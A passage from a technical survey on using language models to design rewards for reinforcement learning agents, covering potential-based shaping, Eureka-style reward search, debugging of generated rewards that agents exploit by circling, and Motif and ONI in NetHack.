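The size of φ can also affect learning. When φ is positive, a small improvement can earn a negative reward. At γ = 0.99 and φ = 0.6, for example, the agent loses reward unless φ rises by more than about 0.006, so a potential that tracks gradual progress may discourage small steps in the right direction. The potential should also stay below the reward for reaching the goal. In the key-and-door puzzle, an agent that uses half of its allowed steps earns 0.55 at the goal but loses 0.6 in potential, so its final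 action earns −0.05. Finishing is still the best choice, because the agent would lose the 0.6 anyway when time ran out, but the negative reward can mislead it early in training.

### Getting the potential from a language model

The proof does not require φ to be accurate, so φ is suitable for advice that may be wrong. Language models are a plausible source for φ. In theory, the ideal φ is the true value function, and the rewards that Klissarov and colleagues derived from AI feedback correlated well with the value functions of trained agents.

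In *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used language models to build potentials that would serve many tasks in the same environment. They wanted general knowledge, such as avoiding walls or picking up food, and wanted to query the language model only once, before training on any task.

They first collected experience with random network distillation (RND), an exploration method that rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. They trained the RND agent for 5 million steps and saved 50 episodes after every 500,000 steps. The saved data contained states and actions but no task. They then turned short stretches of this experience into captions and asked the language model about them in three ways.

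**Code.** The model writes a Python function that takes the current observation and up to five earlier observations and actions, and returns a value for φ. The prompt describes the environment and includes sample trajectories. After each draft, the researchers run the function on sampled data and show the model the resulting values, broken into their components, along with any error messages. They stop after 20 rounds because further rounds tended to add unnecessary or inaccurate code.

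**Preferences.** The language model compares two five-step trajectories and picks the better one. A small neural network learns the potential φ from these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, scoring each trajectory by the sum of φ over its steps. When the language model gives no preference, an extra term in the training objective pulls the predicted probability towards one half, so the pair still provides information. Klissarov and colleagues used AI feedback directly as a reward in *Motif*, whereas here it only determines the potential.

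**Goals.** The model reads a trajectory and lists goals that the agent might reach from there. The researchers store these lists in a library. During training, a sentence encoder finds the three stored trajectories most similar to the agent's recent history and retrieves their goals. It then measures how similar the agent's situation is to each goal, and φ is the highest of these similarities. This variant needs captions throughout training, whereas the other two need them only for the saved data.

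| Variant | Model queries | Cost with GPT-4 | Cost with GPT-3.5 | Time on one MiniGrid task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 50 | $18 | $0.15 | 6.6 hours |
| Preferences | 2,000 | $90 | $1.50 | 6.7 hours |
| Goals | 500 | $54 | $0.90 | 25.4 hours |

The exploration methods that Zhang and colleagues used as baselines took 11.5 to 17.9 hours on the same task. The goal variant was slower because it computed text embeddings at every stage of training.

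### Results in MiniGrid and Crafter

All the agents in the main experiments learned with PPO. The baselines were the novelty-based methods RND and NovelD, along with Lang-ND and L-NovelD, which judge novelty from text descriptions. Results are averages over five runs.

In MiniGrid, the agent had to go to a particular object, such as a red ball, among several distractors. Maps for these tasks are usually 5 to 8 squares wide, but Zhang and colleagues enlarged them to between 20 and 30. All three variants generally learned faster than the baselines. On a map 30 squares wide, they also performed well against Motif and ELLM, a method that rewards agents for reaching goals suggested by a language model, although the researchers gave those two methods task-specific data.

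In Crafter, the researchers turned individual achievements into separate tasks that rewarded only that achievement. They also split the game's general "do" action into eating, drinking, attacking and collecting, which made the captions easier to write. They could not use the code variant because Crafter's observations are images. The preference and goal variants beat the baselines on most tasks, with clear gains on tasks that need a sequence of steps, such as making a wooden pickaxe.

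In the transfer tests, the potentials sped up learning when the target was a key or a purple object, even though the exploration data from MiniGrid included no tasks with these targets. They also helped with two new types of task: visiting two objects in order, which the baselines could hardly solve, and picking up an object after reaching it. The code variant was less stable than the other two on some of these tasks. As maps grew from 20 to 30 squares, the returns of all three variants after 2 million steps stayed high, while those of most baselines dropped sharply.

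These tests show that the potential can be reused, but not that a trained agent can handle unfamiliar situations, because the researchers trained a new policy for each task. The new tasks are also very similar to the old ones. An agent looking for a purple key has to cross the same kind of map and avoid the same walls as one looking for a red ball, so a potential that rewards sensible movement would help with both.

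Reuse also matters for the claim about sample efficiency. Collecting the data took 5 million steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared agents on maps of different sizes after 2 million. For a single task, the steps needed to collect the data could cancel out the steps saved in training.

Random data may avoid most of it. When the researchers replaced the RND data with trajectories from random policies, the potentials still worked well for navigation in MiniGrid. They helped less with making the wooden pickaxe in Crafter, probably because random play rarely produces anything that resembles crafting. This weaker result in Crafter weakens the claim that the Crafter knowledge came from exploration without a task, since the paper's appendix says the agent that collected the Crafter data pursued the game's own reward for achievements and health. The later tasks came from the same list of achievements.

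The choice of language model mattered most for code. GPT-3.5 wrote worse functions than GPT-4 and produced more runtime errors, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 could not write valid code. With preferences and goals, switching from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 made almost no difference in MiniGrid but a visible difference in crafting. For these two, Llama 2 was only slightly worse than the GPT models, which fits the other results from 2024, in which small models gave useful feedback. Current models write much better code than GPT-3.5, so the code variant would probably do better now.

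### Does the method meet the conditions of the theorem?

Zhang and colleagues derive G′ = G − φ(s₀), but they define G as a plain sum of rewards, while the last line of their proof requires the discounted sum. This is easy to correct because they define the return with discounting elsewhere in the paper. A more important problem is that their derivation uses an infinite sum and states no condition on terminal states, although episodes in both MiniGrid and Crafter end. The guarantee holds for their agents only if the program set φ to 0 at the end of every episode, including timeouts.

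Their potentials also depend on recent history, while the theorem concerns a function of the state. The terms still cancel when φ(h_t) replaces φ(s_t), where h_t is the agent's history up to step t, because each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The program only has to use the same value both times. The terms would not cancel if it scored the same moment from two different windows of history.

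However, two visits to the same state can now have different potentials, depending on how the agent got there. A value network that receives only the current observation cannot distinguish these visits, so the differences act as noise and may slow learning. Giving the agent the same five steps of history would solve this.

### Shaping from language and vision models since 2024

Much of the work on rewards written by language models doesn't use the potential form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its generated rewards aren't guaranteed to keep the best policy unchanged, because they omit the discount correction and may include terms such as penalties for standing still. It notes that even a bonus given once per episode can change which trajectory is best, and that bonuses given at every step can favour a longer route. Two other papers from 2026 do aim for the guarantee, and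 *World Potential Model* (2026) describes pretrained knowledge as "progress potentials" in its subtitle.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, let a language model divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress towards the current one. They claim that the model's scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the best policy. Their formula is

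$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g)$$

where g is the current subgoal. The terms cancel while g stays the same, but not when it changes. Suppose the agent picks up the key under the subgoal "fetch the key", which gives it a score of 1. The subgoal then becomes "open the door", and the same situation scores 0.4. The program added 0.99 × 1 for reaching this situation but subtracts only 0.99 × 0.4 for leaving it, so the agent keeps about 0.59. Since the system can also make new plans after failures, an agent might collect such leftovers more than once. Using the new subgoal g′ in the first term would restore the cancellation.

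Their numerical check does not detect this problem because its three-state example has no subgoals. The example also violates the condition that the potential be 0 at terminal states. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 everywhere, the best return falls from 0.90 to 0.71, which equals 0.90 − 1 + 0.81, where 0.81 is the terminal potential discounted over two steps. The best policy happened to stay the same, but the example has only one way to finish, so it cannot reproduce the mistake that Grześ describes.

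Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, follow the conditions more closely. They use a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, so no one has to write captions. The model compares pairs of images from a simulated robot and picks the one closer to a written goal. A network learns a score from these choices. The researchers map the score to the range from 0 to 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, and set it to 0 in terminal states.

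Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they also reported how using a learned score as a potential compares with adding it directly to the task reward. On all five robot tasks, with five runs each, the potential sped up learning compared with the sparse reward alone. The direct method, a version of RL-VLM-F, did about as well when opening a window and a microwave. On the other three tasks (pressing a button, turning on a burner and using a light switch), it interfered with learning and could settle on a worse policy. The potential-based method used labels of modest quality. On the button task, the model chose correctly in 59% of comparisons, while always picking the same side would score 49.5%. In the tabletop robot-arm tasks, the model picked the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of the order of the images.

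Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave wrong labels at a rate they set, to separate the value of the advice from the value of shaping itself. They trained 20 agents at each rate to open a door. More accurate labels led to faster learning, and labels that were mostly wrong slowed the agents down at first. But even agents that received only wrong labels learned the task and eventually outperformed those with no shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any dense reward may have made exploration more efficient, even when it pointed away from the goal.

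That result makes the gains in MiniGrid and Crafter harder to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues did not test potentials with deliberately wrong or random scores. In Crafter, the weaker results with GPT-3.5 suggest that the model's knowledge contributed. In MiniGrid, where GPT-3.5 did as well as GPT-4 with preferences and goals, more of the gain may have come simply from having a dense reward.

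## Having the model write the reward as code

A language model can write a reward function as a short program, which people can read and edit. Zhang and colleagues used such programs as potentials, but most other researchers let the model write the reward freely and give up the protection of potential-based shaping. They weed out bad rewards by training an agent with each candidate and measuring how well the agent does the task.

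### How Eureka searches for a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, used GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots. They treat reward design as a search for

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R} F(\mathcal{A}(R))$$

where R is a candidate reward function, 𝒜(R) is the policy that results from training with it, and F is a *fitness function* that measures how well this policy does the actual task. The agent learns only from R. For a robot arm that opens a cabinet, F is 1 once the cabinet has opened past a set point and 0 before that, while R might also reward the arm for moving its gripper towards the handle.

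Each round of the search has five steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the environment's source code that defines the robot's observations. A script removes the rest. The prompt gives general advice on format, but no reward template and no example for the task.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Some of them crash. If half did, the chance of all 16 crashing would be 1 in 65,536, and in practice at least one of the first 16 ran in every environment.
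3. The search program trains an agent with PPO on each reward that runs.
4. It picks the reward whose agent scored highest on F and turns the statistics from that training run into a text summary.
5. GPT-4 reads the reward and the summary, then writes 16 revised versions for the next round.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds per search and five searches per task, which makes up to 400 candidate rewards for each task.

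Every reward function must return its separate components as well as their total, so the summary can show GPT-4 how each component changed during training, alongside the task score. The prompt also suggests rewriting the whole function if success stays near zero. If a component hardly changes, the prompt suggests rescaling, rewriting or dropping it, and if one component is much larger than the others, it suggests shrinking that component.

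GPT-4 made a revision of this kind in one search for a reward that would make a humanoid run. The reward was e^(speed) plus e^(torso height). During training, the speed component rose from about 1 to 204, while the height component stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that posture had little influence, so it divided the speed by 5 and the height by 10 before taking the exponentials. At the same speed and height, the two components would be about 2.9 and 1.1. GPT-4 also added a penalty for energetic movements, and the task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

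GPT-4's explanation of a revision doesn't always match its code. For a robot hand that turns an object, it added what it called a penalty for large angular velocities. For speeds ω above 5, the penalty was

$$e^{-10(\omega - 5)}$$

This is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 but less than 0.01 at 5.5, so the code penalises spinning slightly too fast but barely penalises spinning much too fast. The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, so a search guided by that score would not detect the error, though a person who read the formula could.

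### Eureka's results

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks, nine from the IsaacGym simulator and 20 from Dexterity, a benchmark for a pair of robot hands. They compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Eureka did as well or better on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. Ma and colleagues write in their abstract that Eureka "outperforms" experts on 83% of tasks, but this figure (24 of 29) includes ties.

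The human rewards had an advantage in this comparison because the benchmark's designers had tuned the PPO settings to work well with them. But Eureka chose the best of up to 400 candidates using the same measure that decided the final comparison, and nobody searched for improvements to the human rewards in this way. Ma and colleagues trained five new agents with each final reward, so the result doesn't rest on one lucky training run. The experiment therefore supports the claim that GPT-4 with a large search can beat an expert's published reward, though an expert who could test 400 variants might also do much better than that reward.

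The search can also start from a human-written reward, which combines human and machine knowledge. In a task with a kettle and a bucket, an agent trained on the human reward succeeded in 11% of attempts, and one trained on GPT-4's first revision of that reward succeeded in 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at turning them into a reward.

Two ablations, experiments that remove part of a method, indicate that the feedback matters. When GPT-4 received only the task score after each round, without the component values, the average score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%. The drop was larger for robots with more variables to control. In the other ablation, GPT-4 wrote 32 first attempts with no feedback, and these did worse than two rounds of 16. GPT-3.5's rewards were weaker than GPT-4's but matched or beat the human-written ones on most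 Isaac tasks, which suggests that the search can make up for some of a model's limitations.

Ma and colleagues calculated Eureka's rewards and the human ones for the same stretches of training and found mostly weak correlations, with a few negative ones. One Eureka reward for the cabinet task had a correlation of −0.30 with the human reward, yet an agent trained on it scored about 12 times as high as one trained on the human reward, on a scale where 0 is the result of training on F alone. A designer therefore can't judge such a reward by how closely it resembles an expert's, and has to rely heavily on F.

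### A correct success measure and a fast simulator

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* points out that Eureka depends on a fitness function that somebody else supplies.

This 2025 paper calls the dependence a serious limitation, because Eureka can refine a reward but cannot define good performance. If F is wrong, the search will favour rewards that produce the wrong behaviour.

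In the Dexterity benchmark, for example, the kettle task is described as pouring water into a bucket, but its F counts a success whenever the spout comes within 0.05 of the bucket, whether or not any water leaves the kettle. The 91% above is a success rate on that test. Another task, DoorCloseInward, is described as opening a closed door, although its name and success test both concern closing one. The search could still find a high-scoring reward there, because it selects candidates by F regardless of the description. Where no numerical measure exists, people can describe the faults in words instead, as Ma and colleagues did for a humanoid's running style.

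The search also needs a lot of simulation, since each candidate reward whose code runs needs its own training run. IsaacGym makes this practical by simulating many robots at once on graphics processors. A single search still took up to a day on eight A100 processors, and Ma and colleagues ran five per task. A physical robot could not practise for that long under hundreds of different rewards.

*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) drops reinforcement learning altogether. A language model revises the robot's program after each trial, so each model call leads to one attempt at the task instead of thousands of training updates. According to the paper, this takes much less computation and time, but is likely to reach lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from long training.

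### Text2Reward and later search methods

*Text2Reward* (2023) appeared a month before Eureka and relies less on search. The language model receives a goal in ordinary language and a compact description of the environment, then writes a dense reward, which gives the agent feedback throughout an episode. People can watch the trained agent and comment, and the model revises the code in response. On 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks, the generated rewards roughly matched or beat expert-written ones in both success rate and learning speed.

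Later methods mostly change how the search uses its past results. Eureka's prompt contains only the best reward from the latest round, so a poor round can lead the next one astray. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, instead keep every reward in a tree, where each branch is a series of revisions. To choose which reward to revise next, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

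$$\bar{Q} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N_{\text{child}}}} + v\right)$$

Here Q̄ reflects the past performance of the reward and its revisions, scaled from 0 to 1. N counts visits, and v comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on. If λ is 0.2 and the parent has nine visits, the square-root term adds 0.43 for a child with one visit and 0.21 for a child with four. If v is the same for both, the program picks the child with one visit unless its Q̄ is lower by more than about 0.21.

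The model then revises the chosen reward by changing its components or their weights, borrowing parts from other successful rewards, reasoning about the whole series of revisions, or writing a deliberately different reward. Gao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods across 17 robot tasks.

In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the same language model three different prompts. One asks for unusual rewards, one for cautious improvements to the current best reward, and one for combinations of two good rewards. The program keeps the five best rewards found so far and shifts its budget from novelty towards refinement as the search proceeds.

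Chang and colleagues compared four methods on six Isaac tasks, all using Qwen3-Max to write the reward code. A score of 0 means performance equal to training on the sparse task reward, and 1 means performance equal to training on the human-written reward. REvolve normally uses human feedback to evolve rewards, but here it ran without that feedback.

| Method | Published average | Average without the cabinet task |
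|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The right-hand column, calculated from the published task scores, gives the same order but much smaller gaps. (Those scores also give REvolve an average of 1.97 over all six tasks, not 1.85.) The cabinet task dominates the published average because the human reward succeeded only 12% of the time there, so R2E's 100% counts as a score of 8.1. Better search seems to help, but most of the apparent lead over Eureka comes from this one task, where the human baseline is weak. Chang and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and no independent group has yet repeated it.

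*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that independent attempts can often match evolutionary search while using a fraction of the text. The paper covers language-model searches in general, however, and in Eureka's own ablation evolutionary search did better than independent attempts. In reward design, training the agents may also take far more compute than generating the code, so a search that needs fewer candidates can be worthwhile even if its prompts are long. *EvoNav* (2026), which evolves reward code for robot navigation, evaluates its candidates in three stages and gives the model correlation scores in the first.

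### How generated rewards fail

A search can discard a bad reward without anyone learning what was wrong with it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* treats the problem as debugging. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated robot tasks, then sorted the faults into three types:

- Reward flooding: the agent collects small bonuses at every step, and these outweigh the reward for finishing.
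- Misread interface: the code misunderstands the environment, for example by treating MiniGrid's action 0 as a direction when it means "turn left".
- Weak shaping: the bonuses are too small to guide the agent. This was rare and hard to tell apart from ordinary failures of training.

The clearest case of flooding came from DoorKey-8×8, the key-and-door puzzle on an 8-by-8 grid. One generated reward gave 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes.

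A calculation shows why circling pays. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an episode can last 640 steps. A lap around a block of three squares by four takes ten forward moves and four turns, so five actions in seven earn the bonus. Over a whole episode, circling is worth about

$$0.02 \times \frac{5}{7} \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{640}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 1.43$$

Now suppose a skilled agent reaches the goal on its 20th action, after 12 forward moves. Its task reward is 1 − 0.9 × 20 ÷ 640, or 0.97, which discounting reduces to 0.80. The forward bonuses add about 0.22, for a total of 1.02. Circling is worth more, so the best policy for this reward ignores the goal. The step limit has little effect on the value of circling, because discounting makes the later laps worth almost nothing.

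Halving the bonus to 0.01 does not reliably fix the problem. Circling is then worth 0.71 and the skilled solution 0.91, so an agent that already knows how to finish does better by finishing. But an agent that wanders for 200 steps before it reaches the goal, moving forward just as often, gets about 0.72, so early in training the agent has almost no incentive to finish.

One-time bonuses remove the incentive to circle. Suppose the program instead gives 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, and records each bonus to avoid giving it twice in an episode. If the agent picks up the key on its sixth action and opens the door on its twelfth, the two bonuses are worth 0.41 after discounting. The skilled solution is then worth 1.22, while an agent that opens the door and then walks in circles gets only 0.41.

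One-time bonuses can still encourage actions that don't help with the task. If the room also contained a ball and the reward function gave 0.2 for picking it up, the agent would gain from a six-step detour to fetch it, because the detour would reduce the rest of its reward by only about 0.05.

### Probing, diagnosing and revising

To repair such faults, the researchers first run a short probe, training an agent on the generated reward for 500 episodes and recording its success rate and average reward. If the average reward is above 0.5 but success is below 20%, the program warns of possible reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. Haiku receives the old code, the numbers and any warning, and writes a new version. This happens up to three times, stopping early if the agent succeeds in 95% of probe episodes. A new agent then trains on the final reward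 for 3,000 episodes.

In one run on DoorKey-8×8, the first reward included 0.01 for every step the agent held the key. With a discount factor of 0.99, this bonus alone could be worth up to 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as reaching the goal. The agent succeeded in 29% of probe episodes. Haiku then removed the bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further across the grid than before, and success rose to 67%. Larger bonuses for the key and door, along with rewards for exploring, raised it to 78%. The last revision dropped the exploration rewards and added a penalty for staying in one place too long. After full training, the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

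The table gives average success rates in the last 100 training episodes, over ten runs. "One-shot" means a single reward from Haiku with no revision.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Revised | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
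| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the three remaining MiniGrid tasks, every method stayed below 8%. The largest gains came on tasks where the agent has to find a key and open a door, which gives the model obvious milestones to reward. Agents did best without shaping on LavaGap and FourRooms, which are mainly navigation tasks. On DoorKey-5×5, PPO alone already solved the puzzle, and one-shot rewards made it less reliable.

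The KeyCorridor result is less reliable than its average suggests. Smaller reruns of the same procedure averaged 71% success over three runs and 55% over five. The five-run average rose to 87% when the researchers removed the text descriptions of events, such as "opened door", that the reward code could read. They suspect these descriptions led Haiku to write overly specific rules.

False alarms about reward hacking may also have lowered success rates. When the researchers switched off the warning, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, again over only three runs. The warning can flag real progress as hacking, because an agent that earns 0.5 for a key and 0.5 for a door but has not yet learned to reach the goal has a high reward and a low success rate, just like one that walks in circles.

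The same rule failed in two simulated running tasks. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of 0 alongside rewards in the hundreds or thousands and warned of reward hacking every time. Haiku responded by deleting useful parts of the reward. The researchers replaced the rule with one that tracks whether the reward is rising or falling. This stopped the false warnings but produced no reliable improvement over one-shot rewards. The debugging loop depends on a meaningful success measure as much as Eureka does.

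### What the revisions contribute

The revised rewards had several advantages over the one-shot ones. Haiku got more attempts, saw the training results, read a list of common mistakes and received specific warnings. To separate these, the researchers removed some of the information from the revision prompt:

| Information given for revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
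| The same numbers and a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers, list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

When the model was given only the numbers, revision did little better than one-shot generation on DoorKey-8×8 and worse on KeyCorridor, so extra attempts don't explain the gains. Much of the improvement came from the fixed list of instructions to avoid giving bonuses at every step, check the meaning of each action and make the shaping strong enough. The specific warnings may help further, but the evidence is weak. On DoorKey-8×8, the full prompt, which includes the warnings, did 10 points better than the list alone. Nearly all of that gap came from one of the ten runs, where success was 1% with the list and 100% with the full prompt.

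If a fixed list of mistakes provides most of the benefit, the designer can put it in the first prompt. The researchers tested this by giving each of three models the list and a complete description of the interface before it wrote anything. In each of ten paired runs, they trained one agent on the first reward and another on a revised version of that reward.

| Model | Task | First reward | Revised reward |
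|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

The fuller prompt raised Haiku's one-shot results by about 21 points over the original experiment on both tasks, and no accepted reward misused the interface. Stronger models also wrote better first rewards, which left less for revision to fix. Revision raised the average in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the greater chance of a false positive across multiple comparisons.

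The lack of significance is weak evidence against revision, though. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision improved four of the ten runs and left the other six unchanged. The test calculates how often differences of this size would all point the same way if their signs were random. With only four non-zero differences, the smallest possible p-value is 2 ÷ 2⁴ = 0.125, which the correction multiplies by six to give 0.75, so even a very large improvement in those four runs could not have been significant. A designer with a strong model should probably start with the complete interface description and the list of mistakes, run a short probe, and revise the reward only if the agent still fails.

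## Learning a reward from the model's preferences

AI feedback, in which a language model compares pairs of events, can supply a reward where reward code would have no variables to read. Much of the work on AI feedback for game and robot agents builds on or tries to repair *Motif*, the method that Klissarov and colleagues tested in NetHack.

### Motif in three phases

In the first phase, Klissarov and colleagues trained ten agents to maximise the in-game score for a billion steps each. They saved 100 episodes from each agent every 100 million steps, so the recordings range from clumsy to fairly competent play. From about 10 million observations they drew 500,000 pairs, and Llama 2 70B labelled each pair "1", "2" or "none". They prompted the model to summarise what it knew about NetHack and analyse both messages before choosing. They also instructed it to prefer agents that maximise the score,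 for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. If an answer contained no recognisable choice, they prompted the model once more and dropped the pair if that also failed.

In the second phase, a small neural network learns to give each message a score. It uses the Bradley-Terry penalty described earlier, with an extra case for "none", where the penalty is the average of the penalties for the two possible choices:

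$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln P(A \succ B) + \ln P(B \succ A)\right]$$

For scores of 1.2 and 0.2, this is half the sum of 0.31 and 1.31, or 0.81. For equal scores it is 0.69, the lowest possible value, so an answer of "none" pulls the two scores together.

In the third phase, PPO trains an agent on the reward

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r(m)\,/\,N(m)^3 & \text{if } r(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

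where r(m) is the network's score for message m, rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. N(m) counts how often the message has appeared in the current episode, and the threshold ε is the median score. The agent can learn from this reward alone or from a weighted sum of it and the task reward.

### What the count and the threshold do

The second time a message appears, the agent receives an eighth of the first reward, and the third time it receives a twenty-seventh. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … is about 1.2, so an agent that triggers the same message forever receives a total of only about 1.2 times the first reward. This limit removes most of the incentive to circle the way the agent did in the key-and-door puzzle, where it received a bonus for every forward step.

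When Klissarov and colleagues removed the division, the agent fell into endless loops. Llama's preferences encouraged it to interact with armour and weapons, which is standard NetHack strategy, and it kept trying to do so even though the actions available in the score task did not let it use them.

Each distinct text has its own count, so "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!" are counted separately. This is probably useful, since killing a variety of monsters is a form of progress. But a caption that included the number of steps taken would be new every time, and the count would have no effect.

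The threshold matters much less, and performance hardly changed across a wide range of values. It sets the reward to 0 for every message in the lower half of the ranking, to remove noise from an imperfect labeller. This also discards some useful information, so kicking the kitten, for example, earns 0 instead of a penalty.

### Results in NetHack

Averaged over ten runs, an agent trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher in-game score than an agent trained on the score itself. Combining the two rewards raised the score further. The agent trained on the score went down the dungeon quickly, because new levels and the gold on them add many points, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent with Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer.

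Motif relied on information about the score. The prompt named three ways of earning points, and the recordings came from agents that had trained on the score. A prompt without those three hints still produced a good agent, though including them improved it considerably. The result suggests that a language model can turn a short description of an aim into a reward that is easier to learn from than the original reward.

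The gain was clearest when rewards were sparse. In two tasks, the agent earned a reward of 50 for reaching the third or fourth dungeon level and nothing before that. Agents trained on this reward never succeeded, with or without a novelty bonus from random network distillation, while Motif's agents made substantial progress even without the task reward. On the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif's agents learned faster, but agents with the novelty bonus performed better by the end.

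The hardest task rewards the agent for finding the Oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations, but an agent trained with Motif's combined reward succeeded about 30% of the time. The section on checking agents' behaviour explains how the agent did this, which changes what the figure means.

Klissarov and colleagues also ran a control that gave every message a score of 1, and it was not competitive with Motif. This control is useful because Müller and Kudenko found that even wrong labels could speed up a robot's learning. In NetHack, frequent rewards were not enough, and the agent also needed Llama's judgement of which messages were good.

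### When the agent leaves the labelled data behind

Motif's reward is fixed before the agent starts to learn. A successful agent goes deeper into the dungeon than the agents that made the recordings, where it sees messages that Llama never judged. The reward network still scores these messages, based on how closely their text resembles the messages it was trained on.

The labels cover rare messages poorly. The 500,000 pairs contain a million messages, so a message that makes up 1 in 100,000 observations appears about ten times, but one that makes up 1 in 10 million has about a 90% chance of not appearing at all. Events from the deeper levels are the most likely to be missing, and a strong agent will meet them.

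Motif handled this fairly well in NetHack. Its agents sometimes scored twice as high as the agents that had supplied the recordings. Klissarov and colleagues then removed pairs taken from the best episodes, or from both the best and the worst. Performance dropped only slightly until about 100,000 pairs remained, and collapsed when only a few tens of thousands were left. Each cut made the data both smaller and narrower, so the test doesn't show which of the two caused the collapse.

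The recordings also take a lot of resources to make, and they depend on a reward that an agent can already learn from. Motif prepared for tasks with sparse rewards by recording agents trained on the dense in-game score. A designer who has only a sparse reward may have no agent that plays well enough to record.

### Labelling during training

Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, removed the need for recordings. Their system, ONI, sends messages from the agent's own play to a language model on a separate machine while the agent keeps learning. The newest messages go first, so the labels follow the agent into new parts of the game. They compared three ways of turning the answers into a reward:

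| Variant | Question to the model | Reward for a message |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Is this message helpful? | 1 or 0 from a stored table; 0 if the model hasn't labelled it yet |
| Classification | Is this message helpful? | 1 or 0 as predicted by a small network trained on the labels |
| Ranking | Which of these two is better? | A score on a continuous scale, as in Motif |

All three divide the reward by the cube of the count. Unlike retrieval, classification can handle messages that resemble labelled ones, but both give the same reward for finding three gold pieces as for three hundred.

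Over five runs per task, classification matched Motif on the score task and both staircase tasks but did worse on the Oracle task. Retrieval performed almost as well as classification. Ranking did not clearly improve on classification, perhaps because these tasks take place early in the game, when few kinds of message appear. With no task reward, classification beat Motif on three of four measures of progress.

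Without a language model, the training system ran at about 32,000 steps per second. ONI slowed this only to 30,000 with retrieval and 26,000 with classification, because the agent never waits for a label. Two billion steps took 19 to 20 hours, during which Llama 3.1 8B labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the observations. In Motif, labelling alone could take several days of GPU time before training began.

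A small number of labels was enough because many were redundant. Labelling with four graphics processors instead of one produced many more labels but did not improve the agents. When Zheng and colleagues kept only one label in a hundred, retrieval did much worse, but classification still performed well.

Zheng and colleagues also tried removing duplicate messages before choosing pairs for the ranking variant, and the agent failed to learn. The blank message, which the agent sees constantly, had become one of about 70,000 distinct messages, so the model rarely compared it with anything. They suspect this made its score unreliable, which would mean that labels need to cover common events as well as rare ones.

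Two other results limit what these NetHack tasks can show about language models. Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter version, although in Motif the largest Llama 2 model had clearly beaten the smaller ones. A baseline with no language model in the loop, which compared the words of each message with the words of a written goal, also came close to ONI on most tasks when it used the same count, so simple word matching may be enough to reward early progress in NetHack. But the baseline failed when the goal contained a prohibition. It produced nearly identical agents whether it was told to collect gold and not kill monsters or the reverse, while ONI's retrieval variant produced different ones.

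ONI improves coverage but does not correct labeling errors. Its retrieval and classification variants never query the language model about the same message twice, so a wrong label stays in the data for the rest of training.

### Preferences over images

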